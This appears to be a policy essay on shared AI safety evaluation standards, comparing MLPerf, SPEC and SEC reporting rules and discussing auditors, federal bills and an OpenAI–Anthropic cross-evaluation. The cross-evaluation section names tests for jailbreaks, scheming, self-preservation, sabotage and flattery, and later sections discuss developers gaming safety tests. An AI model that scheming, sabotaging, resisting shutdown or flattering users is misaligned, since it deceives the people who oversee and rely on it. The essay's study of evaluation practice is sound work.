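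The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) began in November 2024 as a network of government AI safety institutes. Its best-practice guide covers automated tests that evaluators take from elsewhere. It leaves out tests of safeguards and of how models tend to behave, as well as studies of how much a model helps people do a task, and it leaves most problems specific to testing agents to other documents. Developers' own harnesses and private tests matter most in these areas, so two companies could both follow the guide and still have no common measure of sandbox escapes.

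The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a member of the network, is working on a wider set of practices. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers the institute's expertise to an industry-wide effort that could later inform formal standards. The institute doesn't seek to impose requirements on developers.

In 2026, officials dismissed a new CAISI director within days, according to *What Should Be Done*, a Hyperdimensional newsletter essay by a former White House staffer who was about to join OpenAI. CAISI's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The office may since have changed its name, as AISI named a partner in October called the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which is probably CAISI. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand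 AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the government's effort to replace "AI" with "SI". Work on common methods has continued, and NIST, the centre's parent agency, is still taking comments on draft guidance.

The EU AI Office has the clearest legal authority of the five, since it assesses whether developers comply with the AI Act. The Code of Practice also recognises additions by referring to methods that are "more innovative" than the state of the art, and the Act lets a developer that doesn't follow the code show by other adequate means that it meets its duties. A developer can therefore depart from the common method if it persuades the Commission that the alternative is good enough.

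### Why competitors want both a core and an exception

A common core reduces repeated work. If six developers each sell to the same 50 large customers, and each customer has its own safety questionnaire, the developers must complete 300 assessments. With one shared assessment, they would complete six, one per developer. Insurers could also benefit. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of Armilla AI, argues in Appia's launch announcement that AI systems become more insurable when insurers can assess them against credible shared criteria.

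But a developer also wants customers to notice what its model does better than others. If the core doesn't test that strength, a developer that reports only core results gives up an advantage. Each developer would therefore like a core that measures what its own model does well, plus the freedom to add tests that its rivals can't match.

Economists often model this kind of dispute as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give way. Suppose A and B each want their own test to become the core. The winner gains W, the company that gives way gains a smaller amount L, and each month of delay costs each company c. In the symmetric equilibrium, each company gives way at a random time, with a monthly rate λ that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving way:

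λ = c / (W − L)

Either company may give way first, so the expected delay is:

1 / (2λ) = (W − L) / (2c)

If W is $10 million, L is $4 million and c is $1 million a month, the expected delay is three months. If W rises to $16 million, the delay doubles to six months, even though both companies would still gain from an agreement.

Freedom to add private tests affects the delay in two opposite ways. If B can keep its own test as an extension after losing, it loses less. L might rise from $4 million to $7 million, which would shorten the original delay from three months to one and a half. But if both companies can also publish their private results while they negotiate, waiting costs them less. If c then falls from $1 million to $500,000, the expected delay returns to three months. Extensions speed up an agreement only if they reduce the cost of losing by a larger proportion than the cost of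 waiting.

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (1988) compared three ways for companies to settle on a standard: negotiating in a committee, acting alone and hoping that others followed, or doing both at once. In their model, negotiating in a committee was slower than acting alone but gave better results on average, even after accounting for the delay. Doing both at once improved the results further.

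That combination resembles OpenGL, where Nvidia could release mesh shaders before anyone agreed on a shared version. However, Farrell and Saloner assume that each company prefers its rival's standard to having none. That assumption is plausible for graphics cards, because more shared features mean more games. But an AI developer that expects to rank last in a common safety test may prefer no common test.

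### Whether a committee can keep up

In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe studied delay using records from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The task force became noticeably slower between 1993 and 2003, while the internet turned from a mainly academic network into a large business.

Simcoe tested whether commercial conflict explained the slowdown. The task force publishes both formal standards and documents that only inform readers or describe experiments. Companies have less reason to fight over the informational and experimental documents, because nobody has to treat them as standards. Simcoe used participants' email addresses to estimate how commercial each working group was, then compared how long the two kinds of document took. Greater commercial involvement lengthened the process for standards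 relative to the other documents. He concluded that disputes over who would gain from a standard could account for much of the slowdown.

The comparison makes some other explanations less likely, such as a shortage of editors, which should have delayed both kinds of document. But the comparison can't entirely rule out that companies joined the groups whose standards were going to be difficult anyway.

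AI developers have even more at stake in a safety test than most companies have in an internet protocol. Their products also change quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November. The working group that extended SPDX to AI took about three years to release its first fields, long enough for developers to replace the models it had in mind several times over.

Hyperdimensional makes this argument about government standards, warning in the summer that a standard published immediately might be irrelevant by September. The argument applies at least as well to a committee of developers, which must also settle commercial disputes. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, is more optimistic about Appia and expects the Linux Foundation's tradition of open development to help speed up the work. A small membership may also help the planned authority, because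 three companies have fewer positions to reconcile than the SPDX group's 92 participants.

A better answer to the problem of speed is to put only things that change slowly in the core. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should disclose, including the system tested, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. Readers will need those facts about a model released in 2028 as much as about Mythos 5.2. A set of cyber tasks, though, may last only a few months before the best models complete them all, so a committee that has to approve each new set will usually be late.

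### A core that every member already passes

Speed has little value if the members agree on a weak test. Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI. One reason to agree is that developers know roughly how their models would score before they vote on a pass mark.

Suppose developers A, B and C have models that comply with 2%, 4% and 9% of harmful requests, and each votes only for a limit that its model already meets. If every member has a veto, the strictest limit they can agree on is 9%, and no developer has to improve its model. If two votes out of three are enough, A and B can set the limit at 4%. C must then improve its model, fail the test or leave the group.

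The Architecture Review Board gave no member a veto, which made it harder for one company to block the core. The voting rules of Appia and the planned authority will therefore matter a great deal. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance already shows a hint of the problem, since it makes optional a kind of access that Charnock and colleagues include in their lowest level. Security concerns may explain part of that difference, but the industry has also proposed a minimum that requires less of its own companies.

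Defenders of an industry-led core can reply that developers currently know the most about making models safe. Hyperdimensional uses this argument to support starting with the companies' own safety frameworks and improving them with experience. This is a good reason to include developers in the drafting, but no reason to let them set the pass mark alone, because a developer who understands a danger well can still benefit from an easy test.

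Wider membership could help. Appia includes Mastercard, which buys AI systems, and Nemko, which tests and certifies products. A buyer has little reason to accept a test that every supplier passes, but an assessor might welcome such a test if it brings in more customers.

But equal votes wouldn't give everyone equal influence. Besides Appia, OpenAI lists eight groups it takes part in, including the Frontier Model Forum, the main international committee on AI standards, and a consortium led by NIST. A small consumer group can't send specialists to nine sets of meetings. If it misses the early drafts, it may get a vote only after others have decided which questions to ask.

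### When agreement between rivals breaks the law

A majority rule makes a weak core less likely. It also lets two companies write a test that harms a third, though competition law limits this.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device was also vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He helped draft a question to the committee, whose reply implied that a rival's device was unsafe. His company's salesmen used the reply to discourage the rival's customers. The US Supreme Court held the society itself liable, although it was a nonprofit and had gained nothing from the scheme.

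Six years later, in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, the court considered a case in which makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote against plastic pipes. The companies argued that this was a form of political lobbying, because many governments copied the standard into law. The court rejected that defence.

AI developers could face a similar dispute. Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI required every developer to monitor how people use its models. A company that publishes its weights can't do that, because anyone can run the model on a private computer. The requirement could easily be both a sensible precaution against misuse and a convenient way to exclude competitors.

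A 2004 US law reduces the damages a standards body may have to pay, but only if its procedures are open, balance different interests and include a right of appeal. This protection doesn't cover participating companies. An authority run by three developers would probably have to admit others to qualify.

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors, most standards are acceptable if participation is open, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary and access is on fair terms. Whether members remain free to develop alternatives also matters. Allowing private tests therefore has legal as well as commercial value, because a core that forbade them would be harder to defend.

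Agreeing to release models more slowly would be legally riskier for companies than agreeing on a test. OpenAI has promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Companies that pause because governments order it are obeying the law, but three rivals that privately agree to hold back their products would look much more like a cartel, even if their reason is safety.

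### Whether government should own the core

Some of these difficulties would shrink if a government wrote the core. A public agency sells no competing model, can require every developer to take part, and may know about threats that companies don't. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) asks for a strengthened CAISI to become the main federal institution for the safety of the most advanced models. It also argues that federal experts with classified access should conduct highly technical reviews, and that states should not have to. But OpenAI has promised to build voluntary standards with other developers whether or not the government helps.

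Gadinis prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). Hyperdimensional also objects that government pay makes it hard to recruit the best specialists, that procurement is slow, and that foreign governments may distrust an auditor that follows American politics.

The events of mid-2026 support part of this criticism. According to Hyperdimensional, the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable and asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies, although nobody knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Under such a system, a developer that offers an extra test can't know whether officials regard it as a requirement, a useful addition or a waste of time.

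That is an argument for publishing the core, which a government could do. A voluntary system can't make anyone act on a bad result. In September, six companies signed a White House agreement that calls for independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories announced no means of enforcing it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators alone can't change companies' behaviour. She also wants common measurements, ways to report failed checks and a duty to fix what the evaluators find.

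The two positions could be reconciled if legislators required testing and set the consequences of failure, but left specialists outside government to write and update most of the tests. The government would still need enough expertise to notice if those specialists made the tests too easy.

### What the federal bills would settle

Three major proposals from members of Congress divide this work differently. None is law, and Trump has opposed federal legislation on the subject. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

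| Proposal | What it would settle centrally | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | A regulator, evaluations and a power to block models | Developers would face no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a developer can release an advanced model | States could keep stronger laws |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow | States could keep stronger laws, and most measures would take 18 months to start |

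The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would leave developers the most freedom to decide what counts as safe enough. Rubio-Licht reports that it would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their work. Two companies might therefore go through similar evaluations but judge the results against different limits.

MONITOR would make the common measure much more important, because an official who can refuse a release needs a basis for treating applicants alike. If one developer supports its application with an agreed test and another with a private one, the regulator must decide whether the private result can replace the common one or only supplement it. That decision could determine whether a product reaches the market, so developers would have a strong incentive to design private tests that favour their own models.

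The SAFE AI Act relies less on published scores, because government evaluators would work inside the companies and could ask for tests that a developer had never thought of or had avoided. Its main weakness is its late start date. If the president signed it on 1 July 2027, most of its measures would begin in January 2029. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would have released several more generations of models by then.

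None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. The version of the FRONTIER Act that its sponsors introduced in July, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), would have set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, partly to avoid different rules in each state. If states can go further, California could require a test that the federal regulator doesn't. For a developer, that test resembles an extension written by a government, except that it is mandatory.

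With state additions, a company may have to run several versions of nearly the same test, but the additions also offer some protection against a weak federal core. Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in October, shows why that protection could matter. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now.

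### Private assessors and their qualifications

Hyperdimensional proposes that the government license several private auditors. One might specialise in cyber risks, another in biology and a third in how companies use AI to build better AI. A developer they certify could receive some protection from lawsuits or be allowed to sell to the government. Even if no law required certification, uncertified developers might struggle to find insurance or large customers.

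Several assessors could mean several standards. Pepijn van der Laan of Nemko Digital describes fragmentation between frameworks and interpretations as a problem that many organisations already face. Competition between assessors in the same field also lets a developer look for the easiest one. Suppose a model with poor safeguards has a 20% chance of passing any one assessment. If the developer can try three independent assessors and hide the failures, its chance of obtaining at least one certificate is:

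1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

Hyperdimensional's specialised auditors would reduce this risk if each field had only one, but developers would then lose the benefits of competition. The essay also predicts that auditors will converge on good practice as they gain experience. That is more likely if they have to share their methods than if each treats its test as a trade secret. The essay concedes that auditors would at first check companies mainly against the companies' own frameworks. Those audits could reveal broken promises but would do little to help anyone compare developers.

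Whoever licenses assessors will have to decide what qualifies them. The EU AI Office has made the most concrete attempt. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a proposed scoring system that the Office presented to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July. The system would score evaluators on their skills and independence. They should know the relevant field and how to test for large-scale risks, and the developer should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over them.

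These criteria can conflict. The people who know most about a company's models have often worked there, received payment from it or depended on it for access. A strict rule against financial ties could exclude experienced evaluators, while a loose one could let a developer choose a friendly auditor. Workshop participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and managerial independence, and the AI Office says its views may still change.

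An auditor's qualifications also affect how much an extension is worth. If a developer's private test depends on unusual tools for reading a model's internal states, an auditor who has never used such tools can confirm that the developer ran the test but can't judge whether it works. A single competence score could hide this gap. A score for each field would be more useful, since a biology specialist may be a poor judge of a test for evaluation awareness.

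The American companies have less time to settle these questions. They must hire outside auditors by 31 December, but the authority that might certify auditors may not open until 2027. The companies will therefore choose the first auditors before any shared body has decided who is qualified.

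## Rules for allowing additions while keeping a common result

Even a well-qualified auditor needs a rule for results from outside the agreed tests. The body that writes the core standard could forbid such additions, allow them freely, allow them only alongside a required result from the common setup, or allow them for a fixed period and then either add them to the standard or drop them.

A ban on additions gives readers the cleanest comparison because every developer reports the same tests in the same setup. No developer can hide a bad score among flattering ones, and a small company doesn't have to match a large one's private tests. The main drawback is that developers would still run private tests but keep the results to themselves, so a regulator would learn nothing about dangers the common setup misses, such as the network attack that models completed only with AISI's larger token budgets.

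If developers can add whatever they like, a company that discovers a new kind of failure can publish a test for it the same month, and no competitor can delay it. But each developer then picks the results that suit it, and readers may have no common score to compare with those results.

Under a pairing rule, a developer may publish a result from its own setup as long as it publishes the result from the common setup alongside it. Readers get the stronger measurement and can still compare the common-setup result with those of other developers. The main drawback is that the developer has to do a second run. The rule also requires an agreed common setup, and it depends on readers looking at both results.

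A time limit would keep additions from remaining undecided indefinitely. OpenGL's promotion process had no deadline, so anisotropic filtering could stay an extension for more than 15 years. If the core's owners had 18 months to adopt a new test or remove it from the shared report, readers would know when to expect a decision. But the proposer's rivals could vote down a good test if they expected to score badly on it.

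The pairing rule has the longest record of the four, because computer makers and listed companies already follow versions of it.

### MLPerf's closed and open divisions

MLPerf is a set of speed tests for computers that train and run AI models, from the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* describes two divisions. In the closed division, entrants must use the same model as the reference version but may rewrite the software that runs it. In the open division, they may retrain the model or use a different one. Embedded Computing Design's *MLPerf* adds that closed-division entrants may store the model's numbers at lower precision, but may not remove parts of the model or adapt it to the test data.

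An open entry must still perform the same task. The submitter names the model it used, and MLCommons requires each custom model name to link to an official one, much like the anchors for custom tags in company accounts. According to Dell, the submitter must also report the accuracy it achieved and its time limits. Suppose a computer answers 900 requests a second with 70% accuracy in the open division, and 600 with 76% accuracy in the closed division. A reader can see that some of the extra speed may come from a less accurate model.

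Each result's label includes its division, and the labelling rules also cover advertising. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares an open result with a closed one to identify every way the open result would fail to qualify as closed. That would be a good rule for AI evaluations too, because the company would have to list the differences instead of leaving readers to find them. Any score that MLCommons hasn't reviewed must have the word "unverified" next to it. A company that breaks the rules has three business days to take the material down, and MLCommons may bar it from future rounds.

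Competitors do much of the reviewing at MLCommons, which gives each submitting organisation one vote, even on its own entries, on the theory that rival interests will balance. Rivals have a strong motive to find each other's errors, but they deliberate in private. A submitter can also withdraw a result until a week before publication, by which time the organisers have circulated a summary of the scores. This may be tolerable for speed tests, but a safety standard should not copy it, because developers would most want to withdraw the results that regulators most need.

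The open division has not displaced the closed one. AIwire (2025) reports that the closed division for data centres had most of the activity in the April 2025 round, with nearly 18,000 results from 23 organisations.

Marketing can make the open and closed divisions harder to tell apart, though nobody appears to have measured how often readers confuse them. AMD wrote that some of its open results from 2025 "fully satisfied all the same rules and requirements as closed submissions". If so, a reader loses little by treating them as closed. But MLCommons' *Submission Guidelines* set no accuracy requirement for open entries and don't require the compliance runs that closed entries need, so readers have to take more of AMD's statement on trust than if the company had entered the closed division.

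### SPEC's base and peak scores

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) measures how fast processors run a fixed set of programs. The tester first compiles each program, translating its source code into instructions for the processor, and the compiler's settings affect how fast the program runs.

SPEC therefore has two scores. For the base score, the tester compiles all programs in the same language with the same settings. For the peak score, the tester may tune the settings for each program. SPEC's 2017 rules also allow one powerful technique only for the peak score, in which the tester runs a program, records which parts it uses most, and compiles it again with that information.

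WikiChip notes that every official report must include the base score, while the peak score is optional. Each score's name contains "base" or "peak", so people are unlikely to drop the label when they copy the number. If a processor scores 100 base and 112 peak, buyers can see that tuning added 12%, and those who never tune software can ignore the peak score. Oracle's *Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) CPU 2017 benchmark results License* reproduces SPEC's advertising rules, which require companies to state the basis of any comparison and forbid them from comparing results across different benchmarks or major versions.

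For its 2026 benchmark, SPEC lets companies publish clearly labeled estimates, and a company may estimate a peak score without estimating a base score. An early announcement can therefore omit the comparison between the two that an official report must contain.

The base score can also mislead. In 2024, SPEC marked more than 2,600 published results as non-compliant because Intel's compiler had used advance knowledge of one test program to speed it up. Using identical settings did not prevent this because the shortcut was inside the compiler. An AI developer could similarly tune a model to the common harness or to known tasks, and the common-setup result would then exaggerate the model's ability, as a private result can.

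### Reconciling a company's own profit measure

American companies often publish their own profit figures, which leave out certain costs. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress told the SEC to regulate these figures. Free Writings & Perspectives (2025) explains that the aim was to stop misleading uses and make the figures easier to compare with those calculated under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the standard American rules.

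The SEC's *Regulation G* lets a company choose its own financial measure, but requires it to present the most directly comparable GAAP figure and a reconciliation between the two. For past results, the reconciliation must be in numbers. A company with a GAAP profit of $50 million might add back $20 million for closing a factory and $10 million for paying staff in shares, and report an "adjusted profit" of $80 million. An investor who regards pay in shares as a real cost can subtract that $10 million and get $70 million.

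In documents filed with the SEC, the GAAP figure must also have "equal or greater prominence", according to the text in Deloitte's *Regulation S-K, Item 10(e)*. Pillsbury gives the example of a company discussing net income before its own measure and in type at least as large. The prominence rule also covers earnings releases, but not every public statement, according to Winston & Strawn's *Non-GAAP Handbook* (2024).

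Some evidence suggests that placement affects readers. In an experiment published in 2006, the accounting researcher Brooke Elliott found that the emphasis on a company's own profit figure influenced non-professional investors, and that a side-by-side reconciliation reduced the effect. In 2018 the security company ADT paid $100,000 to settle SEC charges that it had broken the rule by giving its own measures too much prominence in earnings releases.

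A safety report could follow the same order, with the common-setup result first and the developer's own-setup result beside it. MLPerf, SPEC and the SEC all make the second figure optional, but if that figure shows that a model is dangerous, a regulator needs it even more than the common one. A pairing rule for safety must therefore require a developer that publishes its own result to add the common one, and require a developer that has privately measured a dangerous capability to report it, even if it would rather publish only the common result.

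### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Some private tests can't be reconciled with a common test because none corresponds to them. Their owners can still produce comparable results by running the tests on rivals' models. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this on each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results in August.

OpenAI (2025) ran its internal tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported the results alongside those for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic ran its own tests on those four OpenAI models, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

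| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, invented facts, scheming | Help with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, sabotage |
| Method | Prepared prompts, and 13 agent scenarios with 100 runs each | Thousands of conversations led by Claude-based agents, hand-built scenarios, and 50 open-ended investigations per model |
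| Settings | Public API for Claude, with reasoning usually on | Mostly text-based harnesses, and some features that OpenAI doesn't offer outsiders |
| Stated limits | Less familiarity with Claude, grading errors, scenarios built against OpenAI's models | Artificial scenarios, Claude models as graders, harnesses that may hold back OpenAI's reasoning models |

Both companies relaxed some outer safeguards to keep them from interrupting the tests. OpenAI said it was not aiming for an exact like-for-like comparison. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic left out OpenAI's o3-pro model because its interface didn't work with Anthropic's tools.

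A developer's tests did not always favour its own models. In one OpenAI test, a user tries to talk the model out of instructions it has already received. Human testers had developed the user's messages by attacking particular models, and OpenAI replayed the same messages to all the others. Claude did better than o3, but OpenAI had designed the test to find weaknesses in its own models, and Claude may have had different ones.

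OpenAI's jailbreak test disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. Claude scored slightly below o3, but when OpenAI's staff read the answers, they concluded that mistakes by the automatic grader explained most of the gap. The grader often misgraded answers that steered the user towards something harmless instead of bluntly refusing, and it made more mistakes with Claude than with OpenAI's models.

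Equal settings could also be unfair. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", a separate set of instructions that has no equivalent in Claude. OpenAI therefore left it out of the main comparison in a test where the model plays a maths tutor who mustn't give away the answer. With the message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75. OpenAI's customers can use the message, so the scores in the main comparison understated how well its products could keep to their instructions.

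Despite these flaws, the exchange gave readers scores they could not have found in either company's launch documents. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 in most respects, and the finding is more credible because it favours a rival. Anthropic also found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini much more willing than the Claude models to help with misuse. When two companies' tests agree about which model is better, the result is less likely to be due to one company's choices.

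A second exchange has been harder to arrange. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies had discussed a new agreement. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, which relays that report, says each would have tested the other's commercial models through an API and promised not to keep its data. The proposed deal excluded unreleased models, so the results would have come too late to affect release decisions.

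For unknown reasons, OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned a deal to test each other's AI. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, suggests obstacles to any such exchange. A company that releases a model after a rival's written warning may face larger legal claims, and a rival with access to the model could use its answers to train a cheaper imitation.

One way to avoid depending on such deals is to make the test open source. Anthropic later did this with Petri, a tool for automated audits of model behaviour, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*. Anyone can run Petri on any company's model. Another way is for an outside evaluator to own the test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with a proprietary one that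 the company wrote. Results from the proprietary test are comparable because Artificial Analysis runs it on many developers' models.

### Additions that reveal risk and additions that offset it

A developer's own result can reveal a danger that the common result missed, or offset a poor common result by suggesting that the danger is smaller than it looks.

Let c be a model's common-setup score on a dangerous task, let o₁ to oₙ be its scores in the developer's own setups, and let T be the danger threshold. If the regulator counts every credible score, the model crosses the threshold when:

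max(c, o₁, …, oₙ) ≥ T

Under this rule, a new result can move the model from below the threshold to above it, but never back, so the developer gains nothing by adding a test that makes the model look good.

If a good private result could cancel a bad common one, the developer could keep trying tests until one produced the result it wanted. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of looking safe on each of ten independent tests, it has about a 65% chance of looking safe on at least one. Private tests used to offset a bad common result therefore need stricter rules than those that reveal risk. The developer should register each test before running it and report every registered test. Someone outside the company should be able to repeat the test, and the common result should stay in its usual place in the report.

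The common result is sometimes wrong, so the developer should also have to explain what is wrong with it. Claude's score in OpenAI's jailbreak test was too low because of the grader. The best way to fix a fault like that is to correct the grading and rescore every model. If Anthropic had replaced the score with one from its own test, readers would have lost the comparison with o3.

An offsetting claim is weakest when it concerns capability. If a model completes 62% of the attacks in the common setup, it has shown that it can complete them, even if it scores 40% in the developer's own harness, unless the 62% came from a scoring error. A claim about safeguards can be stronger, because a good filter can reduce the harm from a capable model. The developer should support that claim with a common test of filters instead of a lower capability score.

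Developers may prefer not to make additions that could reveal risk. Even a careful company faces false alarms. If each test wrongly puts a safe model above the threshold 5% of the time, a company that runs ten independent tests on a safe model has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A regulator that fined companies for every result above the threshold would encourage them to run fewer tests. It would do better to respond with extra protection and a repeat of the test, and to penalize only companies that hide results.

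### One report under four policies

A model might complete 40% of a set of simulated cyberattacks in the common setup and 62% in its developer's own setup, when a regulator requires extra protection for any model that reaches 60%.

| Policy | What the regulator sees | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Additions forbidden | 40% | The model appears to be well below the threshold |
| Additions allowed freely | 40%, 62% or both, as the developer chooses | The model probably crosses the threshold if the 62% appears, but its absence proves nothing |
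| Additions only beside the common result | 40% and 62%, if the developer publishes its own result | The model probably crosses the threshold in the developer's setup, while the 40% still allows a comparison with rivals |
| Additions for a fixed period | Both scores until the deadline | The same as with pairing, until the body promotes or drops the developer's setup |

Under the pairing rule, the regulator sees both scores only if the developer must disclose the 62%. Without that duty, a developer that wants to avoid extra protection will publish the 40% alone, and the regulator will see no more than it would under a ban.

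The number of tasks also matters. If the test has 100 tasks, the standard error of the 62% is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or about 4.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 52% to 72%. The model's true success rate in that setup could therefore be below the 60% threshold. An evaluator would need about 2,400 tasks for 62% to be two standard errors above the threshold. The interval for the 40% runs from roughly 30% to 50%, entirely below the threshold, but it describes only what the model does in the weaker setup, so a regulator should not treat it as evidence of safety. The regulator should require the extra protection while someone repeats the developer's run, because wrongly classifying a model as below the threshold could do much more harm than a few weeks of unnecessary precautions.

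A reconciliation would show where the 22 extra points came from. Suppose the developer changed both the harness and the token budget, and ran all four combinations:

| | Common budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Common harness | 40% | 45% |
| Developer's harness | 52% | 62% |

The larger budget adds 5 points with the common harness and 10 with the developer's. Unlike accounting adjustments, which have the same amounts in any order, these effects depend on which change comes first. The harness accounts for 12 points if the evaluator changes it before the budget, and 17 if the evaluator changes it after. A report should therefore give the scores for all four combinations of harness and budget instead of a single figure for "the effect of the harness".

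The four scores also help the regulator decide what protection to require. An attacker who only buys more tokens reaches 45%, so the danger depends on access to a good harness. If the developer sells its harness, every customer may be able to reach 62%. If the harness is an internal tool, outsiders might need months to build one as good, though the regulator shouldn't assume they never will.

If the body's final decision under the fixed-period policy is to promote the developer's harness and budget to the core, every rival must use them too. A rival that scored 48% in the old common setup might now score 63%, and the regulator would learn of a danger that the rival had never looked for. If the body drops the developer's setup, the regulator again sees only the 40% score, even though the model's abilities haven't changed. New shared reports should stop using a dropped setup, but the record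 of any danger it has already revealed should be kept.

### Gaming

A developer that wants a low score on a dangerous task could run the common setup carelessly. An outside evaluator should therefore do the common run, or at least repeat part of it. The developer and the evaluator should also register the run beforehand so that neither can withdraw it after seeing the result, which MLPerf allows submitters to do.

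Evaluators also need to agree on exactly what they are testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes this problem with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered any prompt that the safeguards flagged, and Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. Through the API, evaluators got a refusal unless they turned on the fallback. Some evaluators therefore scored Fable 5 alone, and others scored it together with Opus 4.8. A common setup should specify which of the two to score, and a test of dangerous capability should also use a version without the safeguards.

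A developer can also hide a bad result by averaging it with better ones. A developer whose model scores 62% on one dangerous task and 20% on each of four others could report an average of 28.4%, far below a threshold of 60%. MLCommons allows people to combine results from several benchmarks if they explain the method, but not to present the combination as an official score. A safety standard should apply each threshold to the task it was written for.

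SPEC's use of "base" and "peak" in the names of its scores is also worth copying. "Cyber-common 40%" and "Cyber-own 62%" would be harder to confuse in a press release than two bare percentages with a footnote. A company could still put only the more flattering score in a headline, so the standard also needs a rule on how prominently each score appears, which should cover blog posts and social media as well as formal reports.

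### Secret tests

MLPerf submitters must hand over the code that produced their results, and their competitors can inspect it. AI developers can't always do this because some of their tests have to stay secret.

Regulators should treat secret test results that reveal risk differently from those that offset it. If a developer reports that its own model crossed a danger threshold on a secret test, the regulator can act at once, since the company has little reason to invent bad news about itself. If the developer reports that a secret test shows the model to be safer than the common result suggests, the regulator should give the claim no weight until an independent evaluator has examined the test and run it. Bad news about a rival from a company's secret test also needs an independent check, because the company has a reason to exaggerate.

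The value of the check depends on how freely the evaluator can report the result. Antonelli (2026) reports in *OpenAI e Anthropic querem controlar relatórios de segurança da IA* that OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed controlling evaluators' safety reports, and that evaluators see a risk to their independence. Developers may reasonably remove dangerous details, but if they can also remove the conclusion, having an outsider run a secret test adds little. The evaluator could deposit the full report with the regulator before the developer sees it, and later publish a version without the dangerous details.

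### The cost to small developers

Every compulsory run costs a small company a larger share of its budget than it costs a large company. Ehsan makes this point about mandatory cross-testing and warns that two dominant companies that certify each other could keep out competitors without making models much safer.

Most of the cost of a pairing rule can fall on the company that chooses to add something. Suppose one run of the common test costs $40,000. A developer that adds nothing pays $40,000. A developer that changes the harness, the budget and the number of attempts, and reports every combination, needs 2³ = 8 runs, or $320,000. It could cut this to four runs by adding the changes one after another, but readers would then see the effects of only one possible order. A regulator could accept the cheaper version from small companies and ask for the remaining runs only when a score is close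 to a threshold.

The fixed-period policy is harder on small companies, because each promotion adds a compulsory test they had no part in designing. If the body promoted four tests a year and retired none, every developer would have 20 more tests to run after five years. MLCommons limits this kind of growth. Its working groups first decide how many benchmarks they can handle, then add at most two per round and aim for one or none.

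Review can also exclude small companies. Only MLCommons members and approved test partners may submit MLPerf results for review, and everyone else must label their scores "unverified". A buyer may take that label as a sign of poor quality when the company just hasn't joined. For AI safety tests, the body that owns the core could review non-members' results for a fee based on the company's revenue, so that developers who can't afford to join could still have their scores verified.
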